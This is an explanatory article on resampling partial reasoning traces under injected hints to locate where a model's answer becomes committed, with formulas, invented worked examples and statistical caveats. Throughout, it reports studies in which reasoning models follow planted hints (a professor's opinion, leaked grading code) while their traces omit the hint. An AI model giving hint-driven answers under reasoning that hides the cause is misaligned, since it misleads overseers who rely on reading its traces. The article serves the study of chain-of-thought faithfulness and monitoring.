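# Resampling a partial reasoning trace under an injected hint to find where a model's answer becomes committed

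## Reasoning traces, hints and what it means for an answer to be committed

Resampling a partial reasoning trace under an injected hint is a method for studying how large language models arrive at their answers. It applies to reasoning models, which write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. An experimenter cuts the trace at some point, adds or removes a hint that points to one answer, lets the model continue from the cut many times, and counts how often it ends on the hinted answer. Repeating this at several points in the same trace shows how the hint affects the answer at different stages of the reasoning.

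Researchers use such counts to find when an answer becomes committed, meaning roughly that the rest of the text no longer changes it. This matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their traces, because text a model writes after its answer is fixed may justify the answer without having produced it. But "committed" has several meanings, and the place in a trace where an answer becomes committed can depend on which meaning researchers use.

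### How a model writes a trace

A language model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The trace grows this way until the model produces a marker that ends the reasoning, and the answer follows by the same process. If the program picks "Wait" where "So" was nearly as likely, the next sentences may recheck a calculation that they would otherwise have built on, and the answer may be different.

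A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same trace, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation to the way servers group requests. The number of requests in a group changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different sums. This can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the program picks, and the texts then differ from that point on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that for one small reasoning model at temperature 0, changes in hardware and group size shifted accuracy by up to 9% and response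 length by up to 9,000 tokens.

A trace is therefore one draw from a distribution of traces that the model could have written. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, put this formally. Let $Q$ be the question, $C_{1:k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the trace (a prefix) and $Y$ the final answer. Then

$$p_k(a) = P(Y = a \mid Q, C_{1:k})$$

is the probability that the model, going on from that prefix, ends on answer $a$. It averages over everything the model might still write. Nobody can add up all those continuations, so researchers estimate $p_k$ by sampling some and counting. If 70 of 100 continuations end on 12 and the other 30 on 18, the estimates are 0.7 and 0.3. In an example from the same paper, 12 leads early in a trace and 18 later overtakes it, while someone who looks only at the final answer sees 18.

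A single reasoning trace cannot show whether the model would give the same answer 99 times in 100 or only 55. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one trace is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer.

### The ordinary hint experiment

Most findings about hints come from a simpler experiment that leaves the reasoning trace whole. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

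Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, used a professor as the expert. One of their questions asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The options include (A) Mississippian and (B) Hohokam. Without a hint, the model answers A, which is correct. When a sentence before the question says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model answers B. In one such response, the model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that the professor's choice deserves respect. In another, it associates the Hohokam with temple mounds and concludes B without mentioning the professor.

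Chua and Evans count a case only if the answer changes to the hinted one. The hint may still not be responsible, because chance variation and sensitivity to wording switch about 1–5% of answers anyway. With hints, the reasoning models switched about 10–30% of the time. A separate model then judged whether each switched response described the hint as a reason for the switch. Under the professor hint, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the training for long reasoning.

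Later estimates of how often models mention the hints they use vary widely. In 2025, Anthropic tested six types of hint, including fake metadata containing the answer and a message announcing unauthorized access to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of the spread may come from the grading, since three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses.

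Claude models released since those 2025 tests still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong than when it is right. A user's stated opinion hardly moves Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward a wrong answer, but what looks like leaked grading code moves it far more. For many of the newest commercial models, outsiders see only a summary of the trace, so they cannot check whether the full trace mentions the hint.

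### Faithfulness, and why a missing hint is disputed evidence

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A trace that argues for the Hohokam on archaeological grounds therefore looks unfaithful if the professor's opinion changed the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this inference confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace describes many parallel operations in linear text, so it has to leave things out. It may omit the hint while the reasoning it includes still contributes to the answer.

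They support this in two ways. One is a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled traces mentions the hint, among traces that end on the hinted answer. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma-3-4B model scored close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. Two Llama models stayed below 0.5, and for hints in metadata or visual markings extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with $k$ as a sign that the traces are incomplete. That seems too generous, because the measure rises with $k$ for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If one trace in ten mentions it, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen independent draws is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, even though nine traces in ten leave it out.

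Their other argument is stronger. They took traces that a model had written under a hint but that never mentioned it, and attached them to the same questions with the hint removed. If $x$ is the plain question, $c$ the trace written without a hint, $c_h$ the trace written with one, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer, the quantity of interest is the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

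Under the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. So the text carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The models were small and not specially trained for reasoning, but the version Zaman and Srivastava published in July 2026 adds reasoning models. They conclude only that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful, and that some traces may still be unfaithful.

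### Four meanings of "committed"

Even when a model openly credits the professor in its trace, the trace doesn't show when the answer became fixed. An arithmetic problem shows why that question has more than one answer. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave the reasoning model Qwen3-32B the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms form fifty pairs, each summing to −1, so the result is −50.

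Wang and Zhu cut the trace after its first tenth and let the model continue reasoning until it stopped on its own, a procedure known as free continuation. They did this eight times, and every run reached −50. If "committed" means that free continuations nearly always reach the same answer, the model had committed by the 10% mark.

They also forced an answer at the same cut point by appending a phrase that introduces the final answer, so the model had to give it immediately. It answered 50 instead of −50, and it kept making this error at cut points up to 80% of the way through the trace. If "committed" means that the model gives the answer when forced, it committed in the last fifth of the trace at the earliest.

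Wang and Zhu describe the gap as a model knowing an answer before it can say it. A simpler reading is that after a tenth of the trace, the model may have only a method that reliably leads to an answer, not the answer itself. Similarly, a student who has written down the right formula will usually finish correctly, but would get the answer wrong if stopped there. Agreement among continuations shows that the outcome is predictable, not that the model has already computed it.

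Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can train a small classifier called an activation probe to predict the upcoming answer from them. An answer is committed in this sense once the probe can predict it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often predict the answer near the start of the trace for questions that mainly require recall. On graduate-level science questions, their probes began at about chance and improved gradually. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tests whether activations from just before the first token of reasoning predict that the model will rationalize a hint.

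In another sense, an answer is committed once a contrary hint no longer changes it. This sense can differ from all the others, because a model can have an answer available before any reasoning and still change it when given a bad argument. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so in most of them the models hardly needed their written reasoning. But when the experimenters substituted incorrect reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms.

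Models can also resist an intervention, which is easy to mistake for commitment. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted correct traces at five points between 10% and 90% of their length and inserted wrong steps, false facts or unrelated text. The models mostly still reached the right answer, though less reliably after early interruptions. A model that recovers at the 10% mark need not have been committed to an answer by then, since it may correct the error and work the problem out afresh. Resistance also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that Gemma-2-9B followed inserted errors to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school arithmetic and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The two sets received different kinds of error, but in a matched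 comparison, difficulty accounted for nearly all of the explained variation.

The measured effect of a hint also depends on how the answer is read off afterwards. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), the inserted hint stated, as if after a careful recheck, that the correct answer should be a particular wrong number. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave that wrong number in 64.4% of cases and the correct one in 32.2%. A forecast of whether the model would eventually finish correctly would not have shown this effect at all.

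For the sum, Wang and Zhu's measurements put the point of commitment no later than 10% of the way through the trace by free continuation, and later than 80% by forced answer. They used only the model's outputs and inserted no hint from a professor, so the points that a probe or a contrary hint would give are unknown. Those points could differ from the measured ones. A probe might first decode −50 from the activations at 40%, and a contrary hint might still change the answer at 90%.

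There is also a difference between reaching a threshold and staying above it. Wang and Zhu date commitment to the earliest cut point at which a set share of continuations, 75% for this model, is correct. On their main set of mathematics problems, however, average agreement with the correct answer fell from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% at the 90% mark, so some answers that had counted as committed must have become less certain again. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues require stability. For a threshold $\tau$ above one half, their commitment point is

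$$k_{\text{commit}}(\tau) = \min\{k : \text{some answer } a \text{ has } p_j(a) \geq \tau \text{ for all } j \geq k\},$$

the earliest place from which one answer keeps at least that probability to the end of the trace. If no answer does, the trace has no commitment point. This is a criterion about behaviour under continued sampling, and it leaves open whether a probe could read the answer sooner or a hint could still dislodge it.

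### Where along the trace does the hint act?

The ordinary hint experiment compares final answers with and without a hint, so it cannot show where in the trace the hint had its influence. Zaman and Srivastava's exchange of traces cannot show this either, because it moves each trace as a whole. The professor's opinion might change how the model frames the question about the mound builders early in the trace, or how it compares Mississippian with Hohokam later on. It might also influence many sentences slightly, with none of them decisive. In all three cases, the answer can switch from A to B without any mention of the professor. To distinguish these cases, Macar and colleagues proposed cutting a hinted trace after every sentence and sampling new continuations from each cut.

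## The procedure and what the measured rate means

The experimenter cuts a trace after every sentence, samples continuations from each cut, and plots the share that end in the hinted answer against the position of the cut. Two designs produce such a curve. In the transplant design, the model writes the trace with the hint in the question, and the experimenter places the part before the cut under the same question without the hint. In the insertion design, the model writes the trace without the hint, and the experimenter adds the hint at the cut. The steps are nearly identical, but the two curves measure different things, and both can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the hint.

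### From one trace to a curve

1. Let the model write a complete trace and answer, with the hint in the question for the transplant design and without it for the insertion design.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. Choose the cut points, including one before the first sentence and one after the last.
4. Build the prompts. In the insertion design, each cut point needs two: the prefix followed by the hint, and the prefix alone. In the transplant design, the prefix goes under the question without the hint.
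5. Sample $n$ continuations of each prompt, leaving the reasoning section open so that the model can go on reasoning before it answers.
6. Extract the final answer from each continuation.
7. Compute the share of continuations that end in the hinted answer, and plot it against the position of the cut.

Splitting the trace takes some judgement. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) splits at closing punctuation, so a trace of $n$ sentences has $n+1$ prefixes, including the empty one. That works for prose, but lines of arithmetic often have no full stop. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies written-out addition and subtraction, therefore treats headings, bullet points and short standalone phrases as separate units.

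Other researchers measure at fixed intervals. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures every 30 tokens. A fixed interval can end in the middle of a number or a clause, where the text so far largely determines the next words. The spacing also affects the results. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* counts traces in which a model had a correct answer early and then lost it. In the same 240 traces, checking every 1,024 or 512 tokens found five such cases, and checking every 256 tokens found seven.

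The continuations must be random samples. If the model wrote the trace at temperature 0, restarting it at temperature 0 from any prefix reproduces the rest of the trace and its answer, apart from rounding differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that the answer then stays the same because decoding is deterministic, so it is no evidence that the model committed early.

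Macar and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per cut at temperature 0.7. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses the insertion design, with 100 samples per question and condition at temperature 0.4.

Some continuations reach the length limit without giving an answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, 44% of one small model's traces were unfinished at a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 11% were unfinished at 16,384. Dropping unfinished continuations is risky because long traces tend to come from hard problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares two prompt formats on completed responses only, which leaves 63 of 128 six-digit additions for the most fully trained version of the model. A hint may also change how much the model writes, and therefore how often it runs out of tokens. Reporting unfinished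 runs as a separate category shows that difference.

### Rates, effects and the commitment point

Let $k$ be the number of sentences kept, so that $C_{1:k}$ now means the first $k$ sentences, and let $h$ be the hinted answer. In the insertion design, each cut point has two rates:

$$f_k = P(Y = h \mid Q, C_{1:k}, \text{hint at the cut}), \qquad b_k = P(Y = h \mid Q, C_{1:k}).$$

The hint-following rate is $f_k$. The baseline rate is $b_k$, which is the same quantity as $p_k(h)$ in the earlier notation. Experimenters estimate both by counting. The hint effect is the difference,

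$$e_k = f_k - b_k.$$

Subtracting the baseline corrects for continuations that would have ended in $h$ anyway. Both sets of continuations start from the same prefix, so differences in the earlier text cannot explain the gap between the two rates.

For a threshold $\theta$ and a set $K$ of tested cut points, the commitment point is

$$k^* = \min\{k \in K : |e_j| < \theta \text{ for all } j \in K \text{ with } j \geq k\}.$$

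The model's answer counts as committed at the earliest tested cut from which the hint effect stays below the threshold until the end of the trace. The threshold applies to the absolute value of the effect because a hint can also make a model less likely to give the hinted answer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model answers the question about the temple-mound builders without a hint, writing 20 sentences and choosing option A, Mississippian. An experimenter cuts the trace at five places. From each cut, the experimenter samples 100 continuations without a hint and 100 after adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.

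| Sentences kept | Hint-following rate | Baseline rate | Hint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The hint's effect exceeds the 0.10 threshold when the trace is cut after sentence 10 but not after sentence 15, so the answer becomes committed between those two points. Testing cuts after sentences 11 to 14 would narrow the range, but with 100 samples per condition, an effect measured at 0.06 could have a true value above 0.10.

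A threshold of 0.30 would place commitment between sentences 5 and 10, and a threshold of 0.05 between sentences 15 and 20. Thresholds from 0.07 to 0.25 all give the same interval as 0.10. This stability is not very reassuring, because it mostly reflects how far apart the cuts are. Shen and colleagues found something similar when they used the time of commitment to tell hinted traces from unhinted ones. Moving their threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 hardly changed how well this worked. They took only five forced answers per cut, so their rate could change only in steps of 0.2, and in most traces it went from low to high at a single measured cut.

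### Other rules for dating commitment

Researchers also use other kinds of rules, and with different rules they can locate commitment at different points in the same data. Scalena and colleagues choose the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most. In the invented hint effects, the largest single change is a drop of 0.22 between sentences 5 and 10, compared with 0.19 between sentences 10 and 15, so an experimenter using the largest change would place commitment between sentences 5 and 10.

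Shen and colleagues date commitment to the first time the rate crosses the threshold, regardless of what happens later. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, require that the preferred choice never change afterward. Zhang and colleagues require that it not change before the model states its answer, and that it lead by a set margin when commitment begins.

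The measured commitment point can depend heavily on whether the rule requires the answer to stay the same afterward. The models in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* could often give the right sum when forced to answer before any reasoning. After the first few steps of working they mostly could not, and they recovered only near the end. A first-crossing rule would place commitment before any reasoning in many of these cases, while the paper's own rule places it late because it requires a correct answer at every later cut. When Okcu and colleagues had a model choose moves in a small grid world, its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

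None of these rules involves a contrary hint at the cut. Suppose every continuation in the invented example ends in either A or B. Without a hint, the probability of A is then 0.90 before the first sentence and never falls below that. By the stability criterion of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.9, the model has committed to A before it writes anything. Yet if the professor's opinion were inserted at that same point, 62 of 100 continuations would end in B.

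### Four combinations of trace and hint

The insertion and transplant designs differ in when the hint is present. It can be present while the model writes the prefix, while it continues from the cut, at both times or at neither. Let $R_k(w, c)$ be the share of continuations that end in the hinted answer when the trace is cut after $k$ sentences. Here $w$ is 1 if the hint was present while the model wrote the prefix and 0 if it was absent, and $c$ is defined the same way for the continuation.

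| | Continued without the hint | Continued with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace written without the hint | $R_k(0,0)$: plain resampling, the baseline | $R_k(0,1)$: insertion design |
| Trace written with the hint | $R_k(1,0)$: transplant design | $R_k(1,1)$: resampling with the hint left in place |

These comparisons can be interpreted using causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. For example, a drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies the method to language models, following definitions that Judea Pearl set out in 2001, and treats the written reasoning as the intermediate variable between question and answer.

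For a partial trace, the intermediate variable is the prefix. The influence that the written text carries is

$$R_k(1,0) - R_k(0,0),$$

which mediation analysis calls the indirect effect. The influence that the hint still has after the cut is

$$R_k(0,1) - R_k(0,0),$$

the direct effect, which is the same as the hint effect $e_k$. The transplant design therefore measures what the text has absorbed from the hint, and the insertion design measures what the hint can still do to a text written without it.

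The direct effect includes everything the hint does after the cut, even its influence on sentences the model has yet to write, so the name is slightly misleading. When the cut comes before the first sentence, there is no reasoning text to carry the hint's influence, so the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect equals the total effect. If the hint works by shaping the reasoning, the indirect effect grows as the cut moves later.

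Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects at the end of complete traces, reading off the probability of the hinted option without letting the model reason further. Under the professor hint, the two effects were often similar in size, though this varied by model and question set. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata stated the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on both question sets they tested, meaning the text written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

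The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose that halfway through a trace the baseline is 0.10, the transplant rate 0.35, the insertion rate 0.55, and the rate with the hint present throughout 0.62. The text carries 0.25 and the inserted hint adds 0.45, which makes 0.70, but the total effect is only 0.52. The two overlap, because a continuation that the text has already turned toward B cannot be turned again by the hint. An exact division is

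$$R_k(1,1) - R_k(0,0) = [R_k(1,0) - R_k(0,0)] + [R_k(1,1) - R_k(1,0)],$$

or 0.52 = 0.25 + 0.27. The last term is what the hint still adds when it has already shaped the prefix, and measuring it requires the combination in which the hint stays in place throughout.

Shen and colleagues give an example of that combination, with forced answers. They gave a small model 50 grade-school arithmetic problems, with and without the correct answer appended as a hint. The median hinted trace reached 80% agreement with its own final answer after 3% of its length, and the median unhinted trace after 73%. The hint remained visible at every cut, so the model could have copied the answer from the prompt whatever the prefix contained. As they note, their measure does not test whether the prefix alone contains the answer; a transplant would test this.

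### What disappears with the hint

The transplant design can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the hint because a standard transformer, the architecture of most language models, computes its internal state at any point entirely from the tokens so far. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they treat the model's state as determined by the prefix, so the probability of a continuation from that state is its probability given the prefix.

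When the model writes its eighth sentence under a hint that mentions a professor, its activations may hold information about the professor that the words do not express, and later sentences can draw on that information. If an experimenter puts the same eight sentences under the unhinted question, the model computes new activations for every token from an input that doesn't mention a professor. Only the hint's effects on the wording remain, such as the facts recalled, the option considered first, and whether the model goes back to check a doubtful step.

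This depends on running the whole prefix through the model again. To save time, software usually stores some of the values computed for earlier tokens. If an experimenter deleted the hint but kept the stored values from the hinted run, part of the hint's influence would remain without being visible in the text.

It also limits what a flat transplant curve can show. If prefixes written under the hint never raise the rate above baseline, but the model usually follows the hint when it stays in the question, then the hint must act by some route other than the prefix text. Perhaps the model attends to the professor's opinion just before it answers. The hint may still have influenced the original trace in ways that are lost when the model reads the same text without the hint.

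The insertion design has two versions, which differ in where the hint is placed. One adds the hint at the cut. This leaves the prefix's activations unchanged, because in a transformer that generates text, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Zaman and Srivastava instead placed the hint in the question, above a trace the model had written without it, so the hint could affect the activations of the entire trace. Both versions belong in the same cell of the table, but they may give different rates.

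### Why a rising curve is not enough

Without a hint, the probability of a given answer behaves in a known way as the trace grows. It is a martingale, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) explains as a fair game: a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the present holdings. Fix an answer $a$ and write $p_k$ for $p_k(a)$. If $s$ stands for a possible next sentence and $p_{k+1}(s)$ for the probability of $a$ once the model has written it, then

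$$p_k = \sum_s P(s \mid Q, C_{1:k})\, p_{k+1}(s).$$

The right-hand side is the average of the next value over everything the model might write, and it equals the present value. The value can still rise or fall a lot within a single trace, even though its average over all traces stays constant.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* proves this for any fixed way of continuing the trace, provided the trace and its continuations come from the same process, with the same question, temperature and length limit. The proof does not cover forced answers, whose average accuracy can steadily rise or fall.

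The transplant design needs an unhinted baseline at each cut, but the tenth sentence of a hinted trace has no natural counterpart in an unhinted one. Because the unhinted average is the same at every cut, the experimenter can use the rate before the first sentence as the baseline throughout. If the average over all traces written under the hint rises above that baseline when the model continues them without the hint, the text is carrying the hint's influence.

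The comparison fails when experimenters choose traces by how they end. The derivation that follows is original and comes from none of the papers cited. It uses only the martingale property and Bayes' rule. Among traces that end in $a$, a next sentence $s$ appears with probability $P(s \mid Q, C_{1:k})\, p_{k+1}(s) / p_k$, because sentences that favour $a$ lead there more often. The average next value among these traces is therefore

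$$E[p_{k+1} \mid Q, C_{1:k}, Y = a] = \frac{E[p_{k+1}^2 \mid Q, C_{1:k}]}{p_k} = p_k + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{k+1} \mid Q, C_{1:k})}{p_k}.$$

A variance cannot be negative. Whenever the next sentence could change the probability at all, the selected traces must drift upwards on average.

Suppose the baseline rate is 0.20. The next sentence raises it to 0.60 with probability 0.25 and lowers it to 0.067 with probability 0.75, so the average stays at 0.20. Out of 100 traces, the rate rises in about 25, and about 15 of those end in the answer. It falls in the other 75, and about 5 of those end in the answer. Of the 20 traces that end in the answer, 15 had a rise, so their average rate after that sentence is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.067, or about 0.47.

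This example contains no hint, yet a plot of the selected traces would start at 0.20, reach 0.47 after one sentence and, if the end of the trace settles the answer, approach 1. A rising curve alone therefore does not show that a hint influenced the answer. This matters for interpreting the results of Macar and colleagues, who transplanted one trace per question and chose traces that had ended in the hinted answer.

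*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) conditions on the original answer in the same way. Its method cuts each trace after a fixed fraction of its length, regenerates the rest, and checks whether the original answer returns. Correct answers return more often than wrong ones, so the return rate helps tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, and the conditioning does no harm for that purpose. But a return rate that increases with later cuts is not evidence that the model decided at a distinct moment.

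Scalena and colleagues filter their traces differently, dropping those for questions the model answers correctly without reasoning and those in which confidence in the correct answer rises by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace therefore shows a substantial rise because of the filter. Their finding that most of the rise usually comes in one sentence is more informative, because the filter doesn't determine how the rise is distributed across sentences.

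An experiment in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* suggests how much selecting traces by their endings can change the result. It resampled from 379 points at which a small model, forced to answer, answered correctly. New continuations were correct 47.9% of the time from the 12 points whose original traces ended wrong, and 98.0% of the time from the rest. Problem difficulty probably explains much of this gap, but someone who studied only the traces that ended wrong would have concluded that further reasoning often destroys correct answers. Across all 379 points, which the experimenters chose without looking at the endings, further reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

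Averaging can introduce selection even when nobody chooses traces by hand. If a plot shows the average after 10, 20 and 30 sentences, short traces drop out of the later averages. In the same paper, forced-answer accuracy among one model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but rose by 8.5 points in total when the same traces were compared from one check to the next. Accuracy fell overall because the traces that finished early, and so left the average, were mostly correct. Plotting against the fraction of the trace completed keeps every trace in the average, but that fraction depends on the final length, which is unknown at the cut, so the average no longer has to stay level.

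### Rival explanations of a falling hint effect

In the insertion design, the curve of interest is usually one that falls, as in the invented example. The fall can occur because the model has committed to an answer, but a hint can also lose its effect in other ways.

Part of the fall may come from the scale, because the same influence changes a probability less when the probability is close to 0 or 1 (a ceiling or floor effect). Before the first sentence, the invented hint raises the odds of B from 0.10/0.90 to 0.62/0.38, a factor of about 15. After the last sentence, it raises them from 0.01/0.99 to 0.04/0.96, a factor of about 4. The hint has become weaker, but much less so than the fall from 0.52 to 0.03 suggests. If the factor had stayed at 15, the hint effect would still have dropped to 0.12, because B had become so unlikely without the hint. Reporting the odds ratio next to the difference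 shows how much of the fall comes from the scale, as does testing a hint to another wrong option with a different baseline.

Hinting at another wrong option also tests whether the model has settled on A or merely ruled out B. Suppose the twelfth sentence rejects the Hohokam (B) because they lived in the wrong region. A hint that the professor favors B may then have no effect, while a hint that the professor favors C still changes many answers. A model committed to A would resist hints toward every other option, so an experiment that hints at only one can place the point of commitment too early.

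Late in a trace, there may also be too little text left for the hint to work. If hints act by slightly biasing many later sentences, a hint two sentences before the end may have little effect even if the answer is still open. Free continuation reduces this problem because the model may reconsider at length, and experimenters can record how much it writes after each hint. They can also test a hint toward the answer the model already favours. If this raises the rate of A from 0.80 to 0.95 at a cut where a hint toward B changes almost nothing, enough text was left for a hint to act. This control works only when the rate of the favoured answer is well below 1, since a rate of 0.98 can hardly rise.

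A model may also disregard a hint because it looks out of place. A professor's opinion is ordinary in a question but odd after fifteen sentences of the model's own reasoning. The basic control is to insert a neutral sentence of equal length, such as one saying that a Stanford professor has also studied the question, without naming an option. If this sentence alone changes the answers or makes the model start over, part of the apparent response to the hint is a response to the interruption. The hint's effect should then be measured against the rate after the neutral sentence.

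*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* includes a similar comparison. At 96 points where the model had a correct answer, the experimenters inserted a statement that an earlier step was mistaken and the solution needed redoing, without naming another answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was still correct in 91.7% of cases. After the insertion described earlier, which named a wrong number, the figure was 32.2%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the number, not from the expression of doubt. The statement is not fully neutral, because it implies that the model's answer is wrong, but this makes its small effect stronger evidence that the number mattered more.

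Finally, the choice of traces can produce a falling curve in the insertion design, just as it can produce a rising one in the transplant design. In traces that ended in A, B on average became steadily less likely, so a hint to B may be less able to change the answer. Researchers can avoid this bias by taking traces at random, whatever answer they reached, or by selecting them with a rule that uses only the text before the cut. If they want to study traces that ended in the hinted answer, they can apply the same selection to traces written without a hint. If unhinted traces that ended in B produce the same rising curve as hinted ones, the shape of the curve is not evidence that the hint influenced the reasoning.

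## Sampling error, computing cost and access to models

A measured hint effect is an estimate from a limited number of continuations. If the true rate at a cut point is $p$ and the experimenter samples $n$ independent continuations, the estimate has a standard error, the typical size of its chance deviation from $p$, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The hint effect is a difference between two rates, so it carries the error of both:

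$$\mathrm{SE}(e_k) = \sqrt{\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n} + \frac{b_k(1-b_k)}{n}}.$$

Both errors are largest when the true rates are 0.5, which gives these 95% margins:

| Continuations per prompt | Margin for one rate | Margin for a hint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±0.35 | ±0.49 |
| 25 | ±0.20 | ±0.28 |
| 50 | ±0.14 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 |
| 400 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 |

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many continuations. In the invented example about the temple-mound builders, the hint effect was 0.25 ± 0.10 after sentence 10 and 0.06 ± 0.06 after sentence 15.

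In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested whether real continuations scatter this way. For two questions, they sampled 1,000 continuations at every token of a model's answer, split them into separate subsets and compared the resulting curves. The differences between the curves shrank with the square root of the sample size, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Many of the jumps visible with 20 samples were noise. At 1,000 samples, the curves were mostly smooth, with a few sharp changes.

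The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If none of eight continuations follows the hint, it gives a standard error of zero, even though a count of zero would occur about one time in twenty if the true rate were 0.31. Exact binomial intervals and Wilson intervals avoid this problem.

### Checking a published bound

Wang and Zhu state that an estimate from eight continuations lies within 0.25 of the true rate with probability at least 91%. They cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error whatever the true rate is:

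$$P(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $n = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-1}$, or about 0.74. The inequality therefore guarantees a probability of only about 26%, and reaching 91% would take 25 samples.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, and the exact probability is much higher. At a true rate of 0.5, any count from two to six out of eight is within 0.25 of the true rate, which happens about 93% of the time. At a true rate of 0.51, a count of two falls just outside that range, and the probability drops to about 83%. So "at least 91%" does not hold for every true rate, although it is close to the exact figure at 0.5.

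Wang and Zhu also infer that when six of eight continuations are correct, the true rate is at least 0.5 with probability 91% or more. Even a valid bound would not support this inference, because it would describe how estimates scatter around a given true rate, not how likely a true rate is given an estimate. A prefix with a true rate of 0.4 still yields six or more correct continuations 5% of the time, and if most of the tested prefixes had that rate, most of those that passed would be false positives. Chance errors largely cancel in averages over their 500 mathematics problems, but the point of commitment in a single trace is much less certain.

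### Searching many cut points

Testing more cut points raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hint has no effect at any of 20 cut points and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Picking out the largest jump in a curve can also mistake sampling noise for an effect. When the true rate is 0.5 throughout, the largest of 20 changes between neighbouring cuts is typically about 0.15 with 100 samples per cut, and about 0.5 with eight.

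Sampling noise makes commitment appear too early when it is dated to the first prefix that passes a threshold. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, looked for the first point where at least three of four continuations solve a mathematics problem. A prefix with a true success rate of 0.5 passes that test 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten such prefixes passes is 98%. Bulut therefore also required the prefix at the next cut to pass. When the first pass came at the last cut, Bulut sampled four more continuations and required six successes out of eight. Thirteen of one model's 16 such candidates met this requirement, but the other model's only candidate did not.

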